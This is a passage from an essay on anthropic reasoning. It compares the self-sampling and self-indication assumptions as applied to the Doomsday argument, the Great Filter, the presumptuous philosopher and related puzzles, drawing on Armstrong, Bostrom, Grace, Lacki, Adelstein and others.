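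In a simple example with 1,000 suitable planets, an early filter lets only one produce a civilisation like ours, which then spreads. A late filter lets all 1,000 reach our stage, but only one gets any further. If the two cases start out equally likely, SIA favours the late filter by 1,000 to 1, because it contains 1,000 times as many people in our position. Birth rank does not cancel this, because every civilisation that reaches our stage has its own person number 108.5 billion, so there are 1,000 such people with a late filter and one with an early filter. Armstrong avoids the original doomsday argument by counting the people in our position, but the same method leads to this second argument for doom.

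Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then withdrew that support in *SIA won't doom you*, a reply on LessWrong. Armstrong objected that the result depends on which worlds one considers possible. For example, there might be two possible worlds with early filters and two with late ones, all equally likely, where one world in each pair has twice as many civilisations like ours as the other. SIA then doubles the weight of the larger world in each pair, so the odds of a late filter remain even. With other priors, SIA can make an early filter more likely, raising its probability from 10% to about 12% in one of Armstrong's examples. Grace answered in the comments that for worlds of any given size, SIA still favours a late filter, and that Armstrong had avoided this by making some of the early-filter worlds larger. Grace's reply seems fair, since there is no obvious reason for worlds with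 early filters to have more planets. Armstrong did not claim to have refuted the argument, and expected that SIA would "still slightly increase the chance of doom".

ADT treats Grace's argument the same way as the original. In the example, total utilitarians who care about every civilisation would act as if the late filter had a probability of 1,000/1,001, because civilisations on all the other planets would choose the same precautions and benefit from them too. They could do so without believing that a late filter is more likely than an early one.

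There are other ways to resist the conclusion. A late filter could be something that keeps civilisations at home without killing anyone, such as a lack of interest in expanding. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (2021) argues that, because SIA favours observers like us, it may support the existence of vast numbers of simulated people more strongly than it supports a late filter. Switching to another rule may not help, however. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *Katja Grace*, Grace's thesis finds that SSA, SIA and full non-indexical conditioning all imply that the remaining obstacles are larger than we would otherwise think.

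Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines another version of the original argument that replaces birth rank with importance. Our era looks like a turning point in human history, but it seems unlikely beforehand that we would be among the most important people who will ever exist. If humanity ends soon, our choices will not shape a long future, so our apparent position is less of a coincidence. The argument concludes that an early end is therefore more probable. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the original, although we need not accept its conclusion.

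## Objections to Armstrong's solution, and the replies

Armstrong's answer depends on the claim that people who worry about extinction are asking about those who share their birth rank. A defender of the Doomsday argument can accept all the arithmetic but reject that claim.

### Whether the argument needs a lottery

Bostrom had answered a similar objection years earlier. In 2002 George Sowers argued in the journal *Mind* that a living person is not a random sample of humanity. In a random draw, every result must be equally likely at the moment of drawing, but someone born today can only have a birth rank near 108.5 billion. Bostrom replied in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, as in *Anthropic Bias*, that the sampling is only a metaphor. SSA just sets your prior probabilities, so the argument doesn't need Armstrong's time traveller.

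Sowers compared us to someone counting the balls in an urn that holds either ten or a million. If the boss walks in when the count has reached seven, the counter knows only that the urn holds at least seven. Bostrom objects that "my rank is n" is a stronger statement than "at least n people have existed", which is true in every history that gets as far as n. Having rank n means being one particular person, and under SSA that is less likely the more people there are in total. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007) also rejects Sowers's thought experiment, which matches a model Dieks had already proposed, but leaves the status of the Doomsday argument open.

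Bostrom also describes an "amnesia chamber", in which you forget your birth rank but can still think about humanity's future. Suppose you know that a bomb at the centre of the Earth will go off after either 200 billion births or 20 trillion (Bostrom's totals are 100 billion and 100 trillion). Learning that your rank is above 200 billion would prove that the total is 20 trillion. Learning that it is lower must therefore make a total of 200 billion more likely than you thought in the chamber.

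That establishes a shift towards the small world, but Armstrong accepts the same shift. The odds you give the small world on leaving the chamber depend on the odds you gave it on entering, and SSA and SIA disagree about those earlier odds. Bostrom's reply answers the objection that nobody drew us from an urn, but it does not establish what to believe inside the chamber. Bostrom himself considers the Doomsday argument inconclusive.

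The astronomer Brian Lacki's view is closer to Armstrong's. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) finds that Doomsday reasoning can work for an outside observer who measures a randomly chosen member of a population, but fails when people apply it to themselves. Lacki judges physical theories by what they predict from a third-person point of view. Both the small and the large world contain somebody with your rank and experiences, so learning that you are that person favours neither world.

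The title comes from a parody of Gott's forecast. A teacher reasons that, according to Copernicus, we should not expect to be at the centre of anything, including history. The teacher is therefore 95% confident that the number of people still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion. It could be zero or countless trillions. If our position in history were a random draw, this forecast would be as valid as Gott's.

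Lacki concludes that in the Bayesian version, SSA penalises a large world because any exact fact about which person you are becomes less likely as the number of people grows, whether or not you are early. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, had similarly shown that the argument can be made for people who don't know their rank. With a broad enough reference class, the penalty counts against other minds of every kind, and Lacki thinks it leads to solipsism. The penalty can exceed a factor of 10^40. If astronomers announced finding a galaxy-spanning civilisation, someone who accepted the argument and put the chance of a hoax at one in a billion would still have to conclude that it was a hoax. A narrower reference class avoids this, but the defender then has to justify choosing it.

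Some readers of Armstrong's post thought the whole approach was misguided, including one who wrote that any honest estimate has to start with a model of population growth and specific disasters, which a single number cannot replace. Armstrong defended the Doomsday argument against this objection, replying that under SSA it adjusts whatever probabilities such a model gives and does not claim that doom is likely. The same reply answers Schwarz's point about bacteria. If a colony has doubled every hour for days, you should expect it to keep growing for a while, and humanity's past growth likewise favours a large total. This is a good reason to change the prior, but SSA would still multiply the new odds by 100.

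### Where to start from

One reader wanted to start with even odds between a small and a large world, then shift towards the small one on learning their rank. They were not satisfied with the reply that under SIA you start almost certain of a large world, and asked whether this meant assuming an infinite universe before looking at any evidence. Armstrong answered that it depends on the question, but that the answer is clear if you ask whether a copy of you is more likely to appear in a small universe or an infinite one.

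Lacki finds this starting point absurd, because nobody begins by thinking a galactic future 10^20 times as likely as extinction in 2100 and then returns to even odds on learning what year it is. That is surely right as a description of how people think, but people don't begin in an amnesia chamber either. Bostrom defends the chamber on the grounds that the order in which you receive evidence should not affect your final beliefs, and supporters of SIA can defend their starting point in the same way.

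Anyone who wants to be at even odds after learning a rank of 200 billion or lower has to start out favouring the large world, or deny that there is any sensible starting point. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, calls staying at even odds both before and after the probabilistic version of "heads I win, tails we're even". If you start at even odds and use SSA's chances for each rank, you have a 49.5% chance of learning that your rank is above 200 billion, which would make you certain of the large world. If a lower rank left you at 50%, your expected later probability for the large world would be about 75%, so your probability should already be 75% before you learn your rank.

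This makes it reasonable to ask whether Armstrong has done more than restate SIA. Monton credits the SIA refutation to Dieks, Kopf and colleagues, Olum, and Bartha and Hitchcock, all of whom wrote long before 2019. Armstrong adds the claim that SSA is also correct, as the answer to a different question. In the comments, Armstrong says that the SSA version "does not apply to the question that people generally ask", and is wrong for that reason. But most people just ask how likely humanity is to die out soon, without specifying a proportion of anything, and we can't tell by counting which proportion they had in mind. To conclude from the existence of two questions that the Doomsday argument fails, Armstrong needs an independent reason to prefer the per-person question, such as the later argument that SIA is ordinary updating on one's existence.

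The philosopher Emily Adlam doubts that such a reason exists in some related cases. Her *Questioning Self-Location*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, considers people who know everything about the world except which of several duplicates they are. If you want to maximise the duplicates' total winnings, you should give each an equal probability of being you. If you only want to benefit those without red hair, you should spread your probability over them alone. Rationality does not determine which goal you should have. This fits Armstrong's view that you have to fix the question first. The Doomsday argument also involves uncertainty about which history is real, but if Adlam's point extends to it, it is harder to say that one of the questions is the right one.

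Another of Armstrong's readers applied the per-person count to the simulation argument, which says we may be living in a computer simulation. Suppose the world is equally likely to be natural or a simulation with many more people in it. If each possible world has one person with your experiences, half of the people with your experiences are simulated. But most people overall are simulated, so most would be wrong to say they were not. The two figures are compatible, as they were in the numbered rooms. If the simulation contained thousands of people with exactly your experiences, the per-person count would favour it by thousands to one.

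### Four very large universes

The longest exchange under Armstrong's post is about whether one can reject the Doomsday argument and still do science. A reader describes four universes, each infinite or large enough to contain a vast number of civilisations. The universes differ in how long their civilisations last and in the temperature of the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

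| | Background of 3K | Background of 30K |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all civilisations die out early, with under a trillion people each on average | Universe 1 | Universe 3 |
| Many civilisations spread, with far more than a trillion trillion people each on average | Universe 2 | Universe 4 |

Scientists have to be able to conclude from our measured temperature of 3K that we are probably in universe 1 or 2. But universes 3 and 4 are so large that in some of their civilisations every measurement has also come out at 3K, by chance. One reader asks whether any method can support that conclusion without also favouring universe 1 over universe 2, which would be the Doomsday argument again.

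Armstrong proposes counting the people like us who have observed 3K. Universes 1 and 2 contain many of them, and universes 3 and 4 contain few. The reader replies that if the universes are infinite, all four contain infinitely many, and that such people are rare in universes 3 and 4 only as a proportion of all observers. SSA counts this way, and by that measure they are also much rarer in universe 2 than in universe 1. Armstrong insists that the method compares numbers of copies and ignores other observers, so it works in any finite universe, however large.

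The reader then points out that the result depends on how one makes an infinite universe finite. If one compares equal volumes of space, universes 1 and 2 have about the same number of civilisations at our stage, and more people who observe 3K than universes 3 and 4, as desired. If one compares equal numbers of people, the doomsday argument returns. A sample of 10^30 people contains 10^18 civilisations in universe 1, with a trillion people each, but only a million in universe 2, with a trillion trillion each, so universe 1 has a trillion times as many people in our position. If one compares equal numbers of copies of oneself, all four universes have the same count, and the 3K measurement cannot help distinguish between them.

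Volume looks like the best choice, but it also favours a universe filled with a dense solid that does nothing except simulate people like us. If the volume extends far enough into the future, it might also contain enough Boltzmann brains, which are minds formed by random fluctuations, to outnumber ordinary people with our experiences. Armstrong suggested giving each observer a bubble with a radius of 20 million light years, based on whom they would expect to meet if they could explore it all, or not caring about what happens in the simulated universes. The reader found this contrived, and doubted that anyone cares equally about people a million light years away but not at all about people a trillion light years away.

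Armstrong conceded that "the infinite case is not solved", but maintained that the finite case is. This is a serious limitation because cosmologists consider infinite universes. SSA has a similar difficulty, since proportions in an infinite population depend on the order of counting. But the problem is harder to avoid under SIA, which gives more weight to worlds with more people like you. If an infinite universe is possible at all, SIA implies that you should be certain you live in one, but it doesn't determine which one.

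### The presumptuous philosopher

In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence favours neither, and they are about to run an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times as likely.

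In 2021 Armstrong replied that the odds depend on what the philosopher knows. Suppose that all observers know their birth ranks and the philosopher's is 24,601. Each universe contains one person with that rank, so the per-person count gives even odds. SSA is then the presumptuous view, because it favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one. If the philosopher does not know their rank, and the larger universe is like a trillion separate copies of the smaller one, the per-person count does favour the larger universe by a trillion to one. Armstrong accepts this because, if every exact copy of the philosopher across the possible universes guessed "large", only one in a trillion would be wrong.

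The second case seems closer to real cosmology. We know roughly where we come in the order of human births, but have no idea of our position among all observers in the universe. So Armstrong removes the paradox from the Doomsday argument but accepts it in other cases.

How much SIA favours crowded universes depends heavily on the prior. Suppose there are a trillion planets, and it is equally likely that life exists on all of them or on just one, chosen at random. Finding life on your own planet favours the first possibility by a trillion to one. But if each planet had an independent 50% chance of life, you would learn nothing about the others from finding life here, and the expected number of inhabited planets would rise by only half a planet. The expected number can even fall. Suppose one theory puts life on a random tenth of the trillion planets, and another puts it on just the million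 planets that have oxygen and water. The second makes life on a planet like ours ten times as likely. If the two theories are equally likely at first, finding life here lowers the expected number of inhabited planets from about 50 billion to about nine billion.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends SIA by comparing the presumptuous philosopher to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, according to which enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Both are unwelcome results of simple theories, and the attempts to avoid them may be worse. Carlsmith also points out that nobody should be certain of SIA. For example, someone who is 90% confident in it, and would otherwise be undecided between the two theories, should be about 95% sure of the larger universe, which leaves plenty of reason to run the experiment.

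Adelstein goes further and argues that every alternative to SIA leads to the Doomsday argument and to stranger conclusions. In one example, a device will destroy humanity if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47. Given the populations of the small and large worlds, SSA raises the chance of a 47 from 2% to about 67% before anyone has drawn the number. In a case of Bostrom's, Adam and Eve are the only people alive and would have billions of descendants if they had a child. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under SSA, they can then expect the deer with near certainty. Bostrom has accepted this result, adding that it involves no strange causation and that probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein replies that Adam's expectation would be unreasonable even if a deer appeared.

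SIA has no such effect on future chance events, because its two shifts cancel, but it does affect beliefs about the past. If a poker game a century ago would have made a finite universe infinite only if somebody was dealt a long run of royal flushes, SIA implies that somebody probably was. Adelstein doesn't find this odd, since we often infer unlikely past events from present evidence. SSA can also conflict with evidence about the past. If archaeologists found signs of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us, a follower of SSA would have to doubt the data, because we would then come surprisingly late in the order of human births.

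Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, argue that one can reject both SIA and the Doomsday argument by using a developed theory of how observers come to have their evidence. One way is to leave future people out of the reference class. Adelstein thinks this ignores evidence, because someone who did not know whether they were an early or a late human would learn something by finding out, whatever reference class they had chosen.

 

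Adelstein's defence would be easier to accept if Adelstein did not also accept the infinite case. Adelstein thinks SIA supports the existence of every possible person, and uses this to weaken Grace's argument for a late filter. If there are infinitely many people, the number in our position is the same whether the filter is early or late. By the same reasoning, the same number of people would have measured 3K in all four of the universes above.

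### Rowing across a lake

Another argument for ordinary updating involves someone rowing across a lake in fog. The lake might be 200 metres, 10 kilometres or 100 kilometres wide, and after 50 metres the rower has not reached the other side. This was certain to happen at any of the three widths, so their probabilities do not change. By definition, 99% of any crossing lies outside its first 1%, but the rower cannot infer that the lake is probably small from the fact that 50 metres would be an unusually early point on a large one.

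The rowing example works well against the intuition that we should expect to be typical, but it won't persuade a defender of SSA. Every rower who crosses a lake passes the 50-metre mark, just as every long enough history passes its 108.5 billionth birth. Bostrom's reply to Sowers applies again, because the defender's evidence is that *you* are that birth. If someone had dropped you at a random point on the lake, finding yourself 50 metres from the starting shore would favour the smallest lake.

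Ordinary updating also gives SSA's results if you start from an unusual prior. You divide each history's probability by its population before looking at any evidence, so the Doomsday argument amounts to a prior against populous worlds. Critics find this prior arbitrary. A defender can answer that it looks unusual only to someone who already thinks that histories, rather than positions within them, should start out equally likely.

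### Rejecting both rules

In July 2024, the pseudonymous LessWrong author Ape in the coat argued that SSA and SIA both mistakenly treat a person's existence as a random draw, SSA from actual people and SIA from possible people. On this view, you exist because particular parents conceived you at a particular time. You could not have been born in the distant past or the far future, so your birth rank could not have been very different, however long humanity lasts. Treating it as random would make sense only if souls existed before birth and were then assigned to bodies.

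Like Armstrong's answer to the Doomsday argument, this leaves the odds where ordinary evidence puts them. The reasons overlap too, since Armstrong also holds that people born later don't affect whether you were born. The two approaches differ over the amnesia chamber, where SIA strongly favours the large world, while Ape in the coat sees no reason to favour either world.

Adelstein replies to this kind of objection by separating what could have happened from what you could reasonably have believed. If a poker player who thinks that everything happens by necessity is dealt ten royal flushes in a row, you should still suspect cheating, even if you agree that no other cards were possible. Similarly, you may have been bound to be born when you were and still have had no idea beforehand when that would be. A commenter challenged Ape in the coat with the case of people who grow up in egg-like pods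 and know nothing about parents or reproduction. Ape in the coat answered that they should probably make no judgement, or else spread their confidence over the competing rules. That is a fair answer for people in pods, but it means that knowing about our parents does not settle which rule is right when such knowledge is missing.

In *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence* (March 2026), Ape in the coat extends the criticism to the idea that evidence about where or who you are needs its own category. If you might be in Paris or California and have no evidence either way, each has a probability of 1/2, whether or not a clone of you is in the other place. Ape in the coat argues that ordinary probability theory covers this case, and that the special category lends credibility to reasoning the theory would not allow. The post replies to Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and defended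 self-locating probabilities in *Debate With Ape In The Coat About Anthrpics*. Both accept the 1/2 in the clone case but disagree about which other cases are like it.

Ape in the coat had also criticised solutions of Armstrong's general type, in the February 2024 post *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*. A reader of Armstrong's 2021 essay raised a related worry about someone who doesn't care how many of their copies are right, or in how many universes, and just wants to be right themselves. In the reader's example, an alien tosses a coin each night. On heads it does nothing, and on tails it splits you in two and rebuilds each half into a complete person who feels just like you. The reader expected to see about as many heads as tails over a lifetime of such nights, with no need to think about copies.

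Armstrong replied that different scoring methods give different answers. In the example, if every copy keeps repeating the experiment with its own coin, then after many nights most of the resulting people will remember tails about two thirds of the time, because each tails doubles the number of people who remember it. If we instead follow a single line of descent, picking one of the two successors at random after each split, the proportion of tails is one half.
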